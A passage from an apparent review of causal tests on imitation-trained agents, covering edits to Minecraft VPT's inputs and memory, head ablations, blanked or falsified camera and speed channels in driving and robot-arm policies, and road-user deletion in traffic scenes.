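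No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited individual cues in a cloned Minecraft agent's view. The closest is by Yue and colleagues, who swapped whole frames for their cloned agents in other 3D games. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a similar test on a cloned drone. Swapping the drone's last command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, compared with only 0.01 for swapping its camera image.

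Other recent work either prevents a shortcut during training or tests a different kind of agent. *NitroGen* masked the on-screen controller in all its training videos so that the model could not read the player's inputs from it. The videos still contain other nuisance cues, such as livestream chats and prompts to subscribe.

*Agent-ScanKit* (2025) tests agents that operate apps by giving them only the screen or only the instruction. If an agent chooses nearly the same action from the screen alone, the paper classifies this as a visual shortcut. That is reasonable when several actions are possible, but if the screen has only one button, even a careful user would press it. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) makes a more specific edit for agents that navigate screens. It changes the picture on each icon, for example from a person to a dog, but keeps the icon's label and position, so someone who reads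 the labels would navigate as before.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that play Minecraft by calling prewritten tools. The standard tool for mining diamond ore can find its target in the game's stored map, even if the ore is buried and the agent has never seen it, so erasing the ore from the picture would not hide it from the tool. When the researchers restricted the agents and their tools to what had been in view or what the agents had found by acting, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, compared with 76% to 94% with standard access. These agents were not trained by imitation, so the result is not evidence about imitation agents, but it shows why a researcher must know every route by which a cue can reach an agent.

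### A proposed test set for Minecraft

The following tests are proposed, and nobody has reported results for this set. The human responses are predictions that still need to be checked with players. Each test starts from a saved moment in a game and compares an edited copy with an unedited one.

| Cue | Edit | Expected of a person | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotbar | In the game, move the pickaxe from slot 2 to slot 7 | Selects slot 7 when a pickaxe is needed | Share of runs in which the agent selects slot 7 first |
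| Held item | In the game, put dirt in the agent's hand as it faces stone, with the pickaxe in another slot | Switches to the pickaxe before mining | Share of runs with a switch within 5 seconds |
| Health bar | In the game, cut health from ten hearts to two near a zombie | Backs away or eats | Change in distance from the zombie after 3 seconds, and share of runs in which the agent eats |
| Hunger bar | In the game, lower the bar from ten symbols to four, with bread in the hotbar | Eats the bread | Share of runs in which the agent eats within 30 seconds |
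| Crosshair | In the frame, draw it slightly to the right of the centre | Aims too far left at first, then corrects | Distance between the target and the true centre |
| Block texture | In the game's image files, give oak trunks the bark of birch | Keeps chopping | Change in the log-odds of attacking |
| Time of day | In the game, set the clock to dusk instead of noon, with monsters switched off | Some people seek shelter and others carry on | Total variation distance between the agent's choices and people's |
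| Inventory contents not on screen | In the game, remove wood from slots that are hidden while the inventory is closed | Carries on until the inventory is open, then looks for wood | Change in action probabilities before opening, and share of runs that gather wood afterwards |

Several of these cues appear on the screen more than once. The held item, for example, is visible both in the player's hand and in the selected hotbar slot. Changing it in the game updates both, but painting over the hand would leave the slot unchanged. Game edits can have side effects, though. Minecraft stops a player from sprinting when the hunger bar falls to three symbols, which might itself change the agent's behavior, so the test lowers the bar only to four.

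Each edit also needs its own control. For the hotbar, the researcher could swap two items that the agent does not need at that moment. The bark test checks whether the agent ignores a harmless change of texture, so its control should be a change that matters, such as drawing diamond ore to look like plain stone. A human player would then walk past the ore, but an agent that still went straight to it would be using some other cue, such as a remembered position.

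Agents can respond to image processing that people don't notice, so when edits are painted onto frames, the unedited frames should go through the same software. Yue and colleagues found that a difference between two resizing functions, whose results look the same to people, contributed to the gap between their agent's performance on recordings and in play. The edit must also still be visible after any shrinking of the picture. Yue and colleagues' agents receive images of only 192 by 192 pixels, in which a small shift of the crosshair might disappear.

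Each action needs a measure that suits how often people perform it. *TaskFrame* (2026) gives figures for about 100 hours of play by VPT's contractors, excluding inventory and crafting screens. The players attacked in 20.9% of frames, used or placed items in 3.5%, and selected a hotbar slot in 0.3%. A change in an action as rare as selecting a slot is easier to see in the log-odds, or in a count of selections over several seconds, than in the probability.

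Some starting worlds are easier than others, for example because a tree stands nearby. Yi and colleagues deal with this by running every condition in the same ten worlds, five times each, and averaging the differences within worlds. For this test set, the estimate would be

Δ = (1/W) Σ (Ȳ_w,edited − Ȳ_w,unedited)

W is the number of worlds, the sum runs over all of them, and Ȳ is the average result over the repeated runs in world w. An easy world raises both averages, so its effect largely cancels out.

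The test of hidden inventory contents resembles another of Yi and colleagues' designs, in which they change something after it has gone out of view. If an animal moves while out of view, a player with no other evidence should head for where it was last visible. Likewise, a player whose hidden wood disappears should carry on as if it were still there. VPT receives only the picture, so the same sequence of frames gives the same action probabilities, as Jucys and colleagues confirmed by replaying a recording. If the probabilities differed before the inventory opened, the edit must have changed something on the screen.

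VPT also carries information forward from the previous 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Just after a hotbar change, most of those frames still show the old arrangement, and the agent may respond to the conflict with the new one. The researcher could wait 6.4 seconds before measuring, or edit the earlier frames too. The researcher should give human players the same delay, because someone who has just seen the pickaxe in slot 2 may also reach for the wrong key.

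## Clearing an agent's memory and disabling parts of its network

When VPT succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes 3 to 10 minutes, or 3,600 to 12,000 frames at 20 frames per second. Its network has access to only 128 past frames, or 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues investigated how VPT keeps track of such a long task, first by editing its memory and then by disabling parts of its network. They again used the version tuned by reinforcement learning.

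### What a player needs to remember

A proficient player needs about 20 minutes for the same task and can read much of their progress off the screen. For example, someone with a stone pickaxe in the hotbar but no iron one should look for iron ore. But the player has to remember what is out of view, such as the way back to a cave. *MrSteve* (2024), which extends the Minecraft agent STEVE-1, adds a store of what happened, where and when, because an ordinary transformer memory discards its oldest frames first. VPT has no such store. Jucys and colleagues think VPT has probably learned to play differently from people.

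VPT reads its memory through attention heads. Each head gives every stored frame a weight and adds up information from the frames accordingly:

h_t = Σ_j w_tj v_j

Here w_tj is the weight of frame j at time t, v_j is the information the head takes from that frame, and the weights sum to 1. VPT has four layers of 16 heads, numbered from zero, so "head 0.9" is head 9 in layer 0.

Jucys and colleagues plotted the largest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each stored frame. The last three or four frames always had high weights. So did some earlier key frames, such as those showing a block of stone that had just broken or the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. The researchers speculate that the key frames help VPT recognise which stage it has reached. A high weight shows that a head took information from a frame, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether the action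 depends on a frame, a researcher has to change the frame or the agent's memory of it.

### Editing the memory

In the most drastic test, the researchers reset the memory state at every step, so that VPT had only the current frame. It barely reached a tree, slowly chopped one log and failed to craft anything. VPT therefore needs its memory even when a single frame would tell a person what to do next. But the reset erased the agent's memory of both its recent movements and the stage of the task, so an agent that copied its last action and one that remembered a plan could both fail in this way.

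*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) has the same difficulty with agents that adapt to new tasks through reinforcement learning rather than imitation. One type of agent got steadily worse at a repeated maze, except when the researchers wiped its memory at every attempt. The paper concludes that the stored state caused the decline but does not identify which property of it was responsible. *Optimus-2* (2025) reports that a Minecraft agent's average performance fell by 36% without two components that store its history. This result also shows that memory matters, but not what information the agent uses from it.

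Some cloned game agents do not need a long memory. *NitroGen* reports no benefit from using more than one past frame and suggests that the opening image of each test task gives enough context. Its model receives a single frame and outputs 16 actions at once. Producing the actions together makes successive actions more consistent. An agent that chooses one action at a time may need memory to achieve the same consistency.

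In another test, Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 consecutive frames with solid red, starting at frame 150, to imitate someone shining a laser pointer into a robot's camera. When the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking rose to nearly 100% within a few frames. The less certain probabilities for turning the camera took much longer to recover. VPT was looking at a tree, so the current picture may have been enough for it to resume chopping, as a player probably would after a six-second interruption.

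However, the red frames filled the memory with pictures unlike anything in training instead of emptying it, and these pictures then dropped out one by one over the next 6.4 seconds. The camera probabilities may have recovered slowly because VPT lacked information or because it was responding to the red. Frames from another scene in the same game, like those that Yue and colleagues swapped into their sequences, would be less strange. Yue and colleagues replaced each frame with a probability of one half, including the latest ones, but a memory test would have to leave the current frame unchanged. Chuang and colleagues did this in their driving test by replacing only the past frames, using copies of the current one.

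A much smaller edit replaced a single frame, frame 50, with a later one in which the inventory was open, a change a player would see for a twentieth of a second. Head 0.1 put most of its attention weight on the inserted frame for most of the time it stayed in memory, and some other heads also attended to it, but less strongly. Even after the frame had left the 128-frame window, the action probabilities differed from normal by about 0.1%.

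Information can outlast the window because what the network stores for each frame already includes information from earlier frames. Each of the four layers can look back 128 frames, so in principle information could travel about 512 frames, or 26 seconds. The effect of 0.1% suggests that little of this older information affects the actions. However, a single irrelevant picture is a weak test, because VPT might retain information about making a pickaxe better than information about a stray inventory screen.

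Finally, Jucys and colleagues showed VPT the first frame of a game 1,000 times in a row. Head 1.2 normally gives most of its weight to every fourth frame, and it still did so when all the frames were identical. The pattern must come from the network, not from changes on the screen. VPT's arm moves in a four-frame cycle when it attacks, so training on this animation may have produced the pattern. This experiment cannot test that explanation because it shows only how the head behaves after training.

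### Disabling one output at a time

For the internal edits, Jucys and colleagues recorded 15 seconds (300 frames) of play in which VPT punches the villager under the leaves and then looks up to chop the logs. Each attention head produces 128 numbers. They replayed the recording, set one of these numbers to zero, noted the new action probabilities, and restored the number before moving on to the next. They did this for 16 heads in each of four layers, which made 8,192 edits per frame and nearly 2.5 million in total.

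When VPT's probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, even the most influential output had almost no effect on it, so the edits mattered only at probabilities in between. At frame 20, for example, the most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to head 0.9, which nearly always attends to the previous frame.

The researchers argue that this pattern is not just a result of how probabilities are calculated, because changes in log-probability looked almost the same. They saw some changes near 0%, where the log-probability is more sensitive. But changes in both measures stay small when an attack is nearly certain, so calculating the log-odds would show whether the edits had no effect near 100%.

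A single output may also have little effect because others carry the same information. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found signs of this in robot policies fine-tuned on demonstrations. They trained additional networks to break each policy's internal activity into separate features, then disabled one feature at a time. This made no difference to the robot's success in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested. But in two of the policies, for most layers of the part that generates movements, at least 40% of the edits lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. So how much a network depends on any one part varies with its design.

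### When action scores and task success disagree

Before the tests on single outputs, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues disabled whole heads in VPT by replacing each head's output with its average (*Mining the Diamond Miner*, 2023). Jucys and colleagues report that disabling head 0.9 significantly shifted the network's score for attacking relative to other actions but did not affect whether VPT completed its task.

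Both results could be true for several reasons. The shift may occur mostly when the agent is nearly certain of its action, so it still takes the same one. If it does miss a punch, the next frame still shows the tree, and it can punch again. Task completion is also a coarse measure. VPT gets a diamond pickaxe in about 2% of runs, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1% would require roughly 2,300 runs per condition at the usual 5% significance level.

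The opposite disagreement also occurs. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy that did not receive the state of its own arm. On recorded demonstrations, its errors at each step were between 0.93 and 1.03 times those of the full policy, yet it failed when it controlled the robot. Small changes can accumulate in closed loop. If an edit adds a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, the agent completes 100 steps without such a mistake only 37% of the time.

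A large shift in the action score therefore shows that head 0.9 influences the score. Unchanged task completion shows that VPT can complete the task without the head, but neither result shows what the head responds to.

### Combining internal edits with input edits

Disabling part of a network shows where a signal passes, but not which cue produced it. Head 0.9 takes information from the previous frame, which shows both the tree and the swinging hand. The tree is a causal cue, while the swinging hand is a nuisance cue because it is an effect of attacking. Disabling the head removes any information it takes from either cue.

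The effect of an internal edit also depends on its location in the network. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), disabling 16 random features at once in the vision and language part of the robot policy π0.5 had the most effect in the early layers and almost none at layer 16. The paper explains that a change in a deeper layer reaches fewer layers of the part that generates movements. The weak effect at layer 16 is therefore not evidence that the features there represent unimportant things.

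Jucys and colleagues took a step towards linking an internal signal to a cue. They recorded activity in an early layer while VPT faced a tree and while it faced an empty field, then added three times the difference to the network as it played. VPT kept punching the air where there were no trees. When they subtracted the difference instead, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. But the two scenes may have differed in more than the tree, and the added signal also stopped VPT from doing things it could do before. A control that adds a random signal of equal size would show how much of the change in behaviour came from disturbing the network at all.

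Grant and colleagues combined the internal edit with a change in the world. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm, recorded the network's activity during one task, and copied it into the last two layers of the part that generates movements during another task. When told to put a toy in a bowl, the arm instead stacked blocks, the recorded task, in all 26 attempts. With the tasks swapped, it carried out the recorded task in 18 of 26 attempts. In the control tests, it did so in none of 49 attempts without the copied activity and in one of 48 with a random signal of equal size.

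They then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the copied activity, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts, even when nothing was there. The copied activity therefore specified a place rather than an object, which the first experiment alone could not have shown.

The experiment does not establish why such policies fail when objects move slightly, although Grant and colleagues take it as an explanation. Without the copied activity, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy was using the current picture to locate it. Any agent has to turn "pick up the block" into a particular movement at some point, and its last layers are a likely place to find that movement, so copying old activity into them would misdirect a good policy too.

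A similar test could show whether head 0.9 carries information about the swinging hand. The researcher would choose a moment when VPT is uncertain whether to attack a partly chopped tree, and edit the past frames so that the hand is still. The current frame would stay the same. A player would keep chopping in either case. The test needs four measurements of the log-odds of attacking:

| Past frames | Output of head 0.9 | Log-odds (invented) |
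|---|---|---|
| Hand swinging | Its own | A = 3.0 |
| Hand still | Its own | B = 1.0 |
| Hand still | Copied from the run with the swinging hand | C = 2.5 |
| Hand swinging | Copied from the run with the still hand | D = 1.5 |

The share of the hand's effect that copying the head's output restores is

(C − B) / (A − B)

In this example, the share is 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%, and the last row gives the same share in the other direction. VPT would be relying on its own earlier swings, mostly through head 0.9. If A and B were equal, the hand would have no overall effect at that moment, and the head's influence would more likely come from something else in the previous frame. Copying also avoids setting an output to a value that the network might never produce.

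The test needs controls for both edits, so the researcher would also alter a patch of the same size elsewhere in the past frames and copy the outputs of other heads. Repeating the procedure with the tree removed would show whether the same head also carries a cue that a person would respond to.

Reading a network's activity is not enough to show which inputs an agent relies on. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each language-using policy with over 99% accuracy, even where the instruction hardly affected what the robot did. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) edits the instruction, reads out the action that each layer would produce, and finds that the edits change these intermediate actions. This shows the layer at which the instruction starts to affect them, but only an edit inside the network can show whether the final action depends on that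 layer.

### Unfamiliar memories and a single trained network

One objection to the reset is that VPT rarely had to act with an empty memory during training. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the web videos were cut into clips of at least five seconds, and frames could draw only on earlier frames of the same video. The first frame of each clip therefore had nothing before it. In the shortest clips, that is one frame in a hundred, whereas the test emptied the memory before every frame.

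During reinforcement learning, an empty memory usually meant that the game had just started, because each game began in a new world and the training program did not clear the memory when the agent died. VPT begins its games by walking to a tree and chopping logs, and it tried to do the same when its memory was reset at every step. It may have been responding to an apparent new start as well as to the missing information.

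A researcher could test this by resetting the memory once, while VPT is underground with a stone pickaxe, and watching whether it goes looking for trees. The researcher could also replace the memory with one recorded at a different stage of another run, so that its contents are realistic but wrong. For comparison, people could take over someone else's saved game. They would probably check the inventory and carry on.

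The other objection is that these results come from one trained network. OpenAI trained each version of VPT only once because of the cost, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* argues that results in deep learning tend to vary little between runs. Jucys and colleagues are less confident, citing earlier work in which networks trained from different random starting weights did equally well on familiar inputs but behaved differently on unfamiliar ones, and emptied memories and red frames are unfamiliar inputs.

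The agreement about head 0.9 does not answer this objection. Both studies examined VPT, all four people who wrote the 2023 study also worked on the later one, and three of them supplied its initial code for disabling parts of the network. Results also do not carry over reliably between designs. Grant and colleagues found that, in simulation, activity copied from another task determined the movements of π0.5 in 99.6% of cases, excluding near-ties, but only 52.1% for a smaller policy called SmolVLA. In a retrained VPT, a different head might serve the function of head 0.9, so a researcher would have to search for it again but could repeat the memory edits unchanged.

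## Switching off whole input channels in finished driving and robot agents

Resetting VPT's memory showed that the agent needed it, but not which stored information it needed. Tests that switch off a whole input channel have the same limit. A channel is one source of input, such as a camera, a speed reading or a robot's joint readings, and the researcher blanks, freezes or falsifies it without changing the trained agent. If a car brakes when its front camera goes blank, its driving depends on the camera in some way. But the blank image removes the pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights all at once, so the test doesn't show which of them the driving depends on.

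Blanking a channel tests whether the agent can manage without it, while falsifying it makes it disagree with another channel and shows which of the two the agent follows. None of the studies described here tested people with the same edits, so the human responses are predictions. Some are fairly safe, such as the prediction that a driver who can no longer see the road will slow down.

### Blank cameras and false speed readings

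Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, made both kinds of edit to VAD, an agent that plans a car's path. VAD receives camera images and ego status (the car's readings of its own speed, acceleration and similar quantities). It learned from nuScenes, a dataset of human driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. The open-loop test compared VAD's plan for the next three seconds with the path the human driver took.

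| Edit | Average distance from the human path | Plans that hit an obstacle | Plans that hit the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Rain added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

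The blank images removed the visual information as intended, since VAD's object-detection score fell from 45.5 to 0. But its planned paths were only 9 centimetres further from the human ones on average.

This small error is a bad sign, because a person would not have stayed close to the recorded path. A driver at 10 metres per second who brakes at 3 metres per second squared ends up 13.5 metres short of the expected position after three seconds. With blank cameras, VAD's average error for the three-second plan was 0.77 metres, so it cannot have been braking in most scenes. Li and colleagues also show VAD producing plausible plans without images throughout 20-second scenes, much longer than the second for which a person might glance away and keep driving.

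A blind agent could plan so well partly because the test was open loop. Like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, the speed and acceleration readings came from a car whose driver could see. When that driver slowed for a red light, a plan based on the readings would slow too.

The tests with false speed readings show that VAD follows the speed reading when it conflicts with the camera images. The error grew almost in proportion to the falsification. Raising or lowering the reading by half gave an error of about 3.2 metres, and setting it to zero gave about twice that. VAD's detection score did not change, so it still had accurate information about its surroundings.

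Li and colleagues also set the speed to 100 metres per second, or 360 km/h, and VAD's plans missed the human path by an average of 208 metres. No car in the recordings can have driven that fast, so this result may show only how VAD handles absurd input. Halving the speed is a better test because half the true speed is usually still an ordinary speed for a car.

The results do not show that VAD ignores its cameras. With blank images, the share of plans that hit an obstacle rose by nearly two thirds, and the share that hit the edge of the road rose by half. Part of the rise in obstacle collisions may be chance, because the rates are very low and simulated rain appeared to make the plans slightly safer. Cameras are also less useful in these recordings than they would be elsewhere, because 73.9% of the data shows driving straight ahead. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives ego status and a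 driving command but no images, came within 0.35 metres of the human path, about as close as VAD. An average over such data is a poor measure of driving at junctions, where a driver most needs to see.

The last column of the table can be misleading. VAD scored best for staying on the road when given a speed reading of zero, because it then planned to stand almost still.

Many driving agents in simulators also receive a route point, a position further along the planned route. It is meant to tell the agent which way to turn, but it also shows roughly where the road goes. An agent that has drifted out of its lane could therefore recover by steering towards the point, without using the lane markings. To test for this, a researcher could move the point two metres sideways on a straight road and leave the cameras on. A person following a satnav would stay in the lane, so a path that bent towards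 the point would show that the agent was steering by it. Blanking the point would be less informative, because a person would also need it to know where to turn.

### False explanations on a green-light scene

Some newer driving agents build on language models and write a short explanation before they plan a path, and this explanation might also influence the plan. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) masked the camera images, the ego history (the car's past path and state) and the explanation in every combination. They tested two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, and two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2. Both driving models were trained with reinforcement learning after supervised training, so the results don't reflect imitation alone.

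All the masking results come from a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. In half of the combinations, the researchers replaced the model's explanation with each of five false ones: that a pedestrian was approaching, that the light had turned red, or that the car should speed through, turn left or turn right. If the explanation guided the plan, the five paths should have spread out. In the other half, which had no explanation, the researchers compared the planned path with the human driver's. They describe the results in plots and words, without distances.

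| Cameras | Ego history | Spread under false explanations: OpenREAD | The same: Alpamayo | Deviation from the human path with no explanation: OpenREAD | The same: Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | none | none | some | none |
| on | off | none | none | some | some |
| off | on | some | none | large | large |
| off | off | clear | none | large | large |

When given images, the general-purpose models did not respond to the false explanations. Removing either the images or the explanation made their paths shrink to almost nothing or stop making sense.

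The first row shows that, in this scene, the written explanation did not determine the path, so anyone who read it to find out why the car kept going could be misled. It does not show that the driving models reason unlike people, since a driver who can see that the light is green will also keep going when a passenger says it is red. The rows without cameras are a harder test, because a driver who could see nothing would obey a passenger who shouted "brake". OpenREAD's path did respond to the explanations there, while Alpamayo's never did. However, neither model is likely to have met such inputs in training, so Alpamayo's lack of response may not reflect how it normally works.

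Unlike VAD, both driving models planned very different paths from the human driver's when they had ego history but no images or explanation. A person who could not see should also not carry on as before, but they would try to brake in a straight line. Chembu and colleagues describe large errors to the side as well as along the road.

In a larger experiment in the same paper, models had to plan for a hypothetical change, such as a red light instead of a green one. Only the text described the change, and the cameras still showed the original scene. A person looking at a green light could still describe how to drive if it were red. Over 1,000 such questions, Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of its cases. Software and language models generated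 the reference paths, and automatic checks confirmed that these paths avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The reference paths are therefore reasonable, but they don't show what human drivers would do.

Asking these models what is influencing the car can't replace testing how they drive. Across the 13 models in the benchmark, how accurately a model answered such questions had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with how accurately it planned the car's path.

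### Black and frozen cameras on robot arms

To compare black and frozen cameras, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned two robot models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on demonstrations of tabletop tasks. One camera showed the whole scene and the other was on the wrist. They trained separate versions with and without arm readings, which give the gripper's position and angle and how far its fingers are open. The table shows success in simulation over 450 attempts per condition, with the fault present from the start.

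| Agent | Normal | Scene camera black | Scene camera frozen | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with arm readings | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with arm readings | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents kept moving when a camera feed went black or froze. A person steering the arm by video would stop if a screen went black, and would soon notice if a frozen screen no longer showed the gripper responding to the controls. In one set of tasks, a black camera reduced the average size of the movement commands by only 12% to 34% in the versions with arm readings. π0.5 pushed other objects out of place in 42.7% of attempts with a frozen wrist camera, compared with 5.3% with a black one. It also produced sustained forces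 above 100 newtons in 36% of attempts with the frozen camera and in none with the black one.

Changing when the fault starts shows when the agent needs each camera. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 with arm readings still succeeded in 69.3% of attempts in that set of tasks, compared with 6.7% when the scene camera froze at the same point. This fits what a person would need to do the task, with a close view to grasp an object and a wide view to see where to put it.

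Suh and colleagues then hid either the robot or all the objects from one camera and left the other camera's view complete. These are the success rates for the versions with arm readings, which succeeded in about 95% to 99% of attempts when nothing was hidden.

| Hidden content | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, from the scene camera | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Objects, from the scene camera | 42.0% | 82.7% |
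| Robot, from the wrist camera | 49.3% | 73.3% |
| Objects, from the wrist camera | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The wrist camera therefore matters mainly because it shows the objects. The agents could still see them through the scene camera but made little use of that view, whereas a person would probably switch to it and manage, if clumsily. The test does not show whether the object the robot has to pick up matters more than the others on the table.

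Hiding the objects reduced success more than blacking out the whole wrist camera, which left success at 21.3% for π0.5 and 8.0% for GR00T on the same tasks. Removing part of a channel can thus mislead an agent more than removing all of it, probably because an image of an empty table falsely indicates that nothing is there, while a black image contains no information about the table.

Arm readings and pictures of the robot also substitute for each other. When the researchers hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of attempts with arm readings and 18.7% without them. Hiding the robot from an agent that has arm readings therefore understates how much the agent relies on its hand's position.

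Another of their experiments helps separate the harm of losing the scene view from the harm of giving the network an unfamiliar image. They replaced the network's internal representation of the black scene image with the average representation of normal training images. This average contains nothing about the current scene, yet π0.5's success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%. More than half of the harm from the black image therefore came from its unfamiliarity rather than the lost view. In GR00T, however, the same replacement lowered success with a black scene camera, so the average is not a neutral substitute for every agent.

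On a real robot arm, π0.5 with arm readings put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials. It succeeded nine times with the scene camera black and five times with it frozen, but never when the wrist camera was black or frozen. The conditions ranked in the same order as in simulation, but blacking out the scene camera did much less harm on the real arm, so success rates from a simulator may not carry over to a real robot.

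### A closed gripper without a cup

Arm readings help when a camera fails, but an agent can rely on them too much. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call false completion, in which a robot carries on or stops as if it had succeeded although the image shows it has not. These agents do not signal when they have finished, so the researchers infer it from the lack of further movement. False completion is the case d = 1 and G = 0, where d = 1 means the robot has stopped acting on the task and G = 1 means the image shows the goal achieved.

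One experiment used π0, fine-tuned on demonstrations, to move a cup with a real arm. To make the input channels disagree, the experimenters closed the gripper too early, next to the cup. The arm readings then matched those of a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup outside the gripper. The experimenters ran 50 trials with the arm readings and 50 with the readings set to zero.

| Arm readings | Went on to the goal without the cup | Went back to the cup | Success in normal use |
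|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

π0 usually went back for the cup still standing on the table only when its arm readings were set to zero, which is good evidence that the readings had been overriding the image. But some of the 33 returns may have happened because an agent without arm readings starts again from the cup whatever the image shows. The drop in success on normal runs suggests that the zeros did disrupt π0. A control would set the readings to zero while the gripper is holding the cup and count how often the arm still turns back.

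*ReViP* also includes a simulated test in which an object drops from the gripper, changes places with a similar object, or starts in a new position along with its goal. π0 succeeded in 36% of these attempts on average. Adding a separate vision-language model that describes the current stage of the task raised this to 59%. Success is a less direct measure than the arm's direction in the cup experiment, because a robot may detect that an object has fallen and turn back for it, yet fail to pick it up from an unfamiliar position.

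### Starting pose and choice of hand

A robot's starting pose can also become a nuisance cue. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found this in versions of GR00T fine-tuned to control a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. In the first 306 demonstrations, it started in one pose when the apple was on the left, another when it was on the right, and either when it was in the centre. A policy could therefore choose a hand from the starting pose without locating the apple, and in preliminary trials it tended to do so.

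Jung and Park then collected 304 demonstrations from eight starting poses, each with the apple on both sides. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one with them. The number of demonstrations hardly changed, so the gain must have come from their variety.

To measure which hand a policy prefers, they added up the movement commanded for each arm and hand in the first 120 steps:

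H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

A_R and A_L are the amounts for the right and left sides, so H runs from −1 (only the left side moves) to 1 (only the right side moves). If μ_r and μ_l are the averages of H with the apple on the right and on the left, then

bias = (μ_r + μ_l) / 2

response to the apple = (μ_r − μ_l) / 2

A policy that moves only the hand nearest the apple has a bias of 0 and a response of 1. These values are reversed for a policy that always moves only the right hand. Response measures the effect of the apple's position, which is a causal cue, and bias measures the effect of everything else that favours one hand.

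In one test pose, the policy with wrist cameras still strongly preferred its right hand, reaching with it in 97.1% of attempts even when the apple was on the left. Masking the right wrist camera reduced this to 40.5%, while masking the left one reduced it only to 88.2%. The right camera therefore strengthened the preference but did not fully account for it. Jung and Park treat these figures only as measures of sensitivity, because a masked image may be unlike anything in training.

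They next changed the pose itself, replacing two joint angles in the right arm with those from a similar pose that did not cause the problem. They kept all the other joints as they were.

| Starting pose | Right-hand attempts, unchanged | Two most different joints swapped | Two other joints swapped (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose with the right-hand preference | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 9 |
| Similar pose without it | 0 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 12 |

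The swaps removed the preference from one pose and created it in the other, which is strong evidence despite the small numbers. The control is weaker than it looks because it moved the arm far less. The two joints in the main test differed between the poses by more than three times as much as any other joint in that arm. A fairer control would turn other joints by a similar angle. The swap shows that the pose caused the choice of hand, but not through which channel, because moving the arm changes the joint readings, what the cameras see and the distance from the hand to the apple.

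It is also unclear how differently a person would act. A right-handed person might reach across for an apple on the left, especially with the right arm already raised. None of the 304 demonstrations began in the problem pose, so they don't show what a person would do from it. Recording the same demonstrators from that pose, with the apple on each side, would show which hand they choose.

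## Deleting road users from recorded traffic scenes

Blanking a camera removes every road user from view at once. When a driving model receives a list of road users instead of pictures, a researcher can delete them one at a time. It is harder to decide which deletions should change the car's path. In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo asked people to decide, while two studies from 2026 use calculations.

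### Five labellers and a single vote

Roelofs and colleagues used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records the traffic around Waymo's cars. Labellers watched 20-second segments and marked every road user "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". Their instructions were to include doubtful cases and road users who mattered only because of what they were likely to do. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it.

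On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Their mean distance from the car was 28.4 metres, compared with 49.4 metres for all road users. Most received all five votes, but 24% received only one.

The single-vote rule keeps relevant road users out of the non-causal group. If each labeller independently overlooked a relevant road user 20% of the time, all five would overlook it in only 0.03% of cases. But having five labellers doesn't correct an error in the instructions they all follow. The rule also makes the causal group less reliable, because only one labeller marked about a quarter of its road users as causal.

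### Four deletions

The models in the benchmark predict six possible paths for the Waymo car. Their error is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE:

minADE = min_k (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŷ_t^(k) − y_t‖

Here ŷ^(k) is the k-th predicted path, y is the path the car took, and T is the number of moments compared. The researchers averaged the result over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. Abs(Δ) is the average absolute change in minADE per scene.

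Simply averaging the changes in error would have hidden most of the effect, because increases in some scenes largely cancelled out decreases in others. When the researchers deleted all the non-causal road users, the average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose by only 0.019 metres, but its Abs(Δ), the average size of the change regardless of direction, was 0.141 metres.

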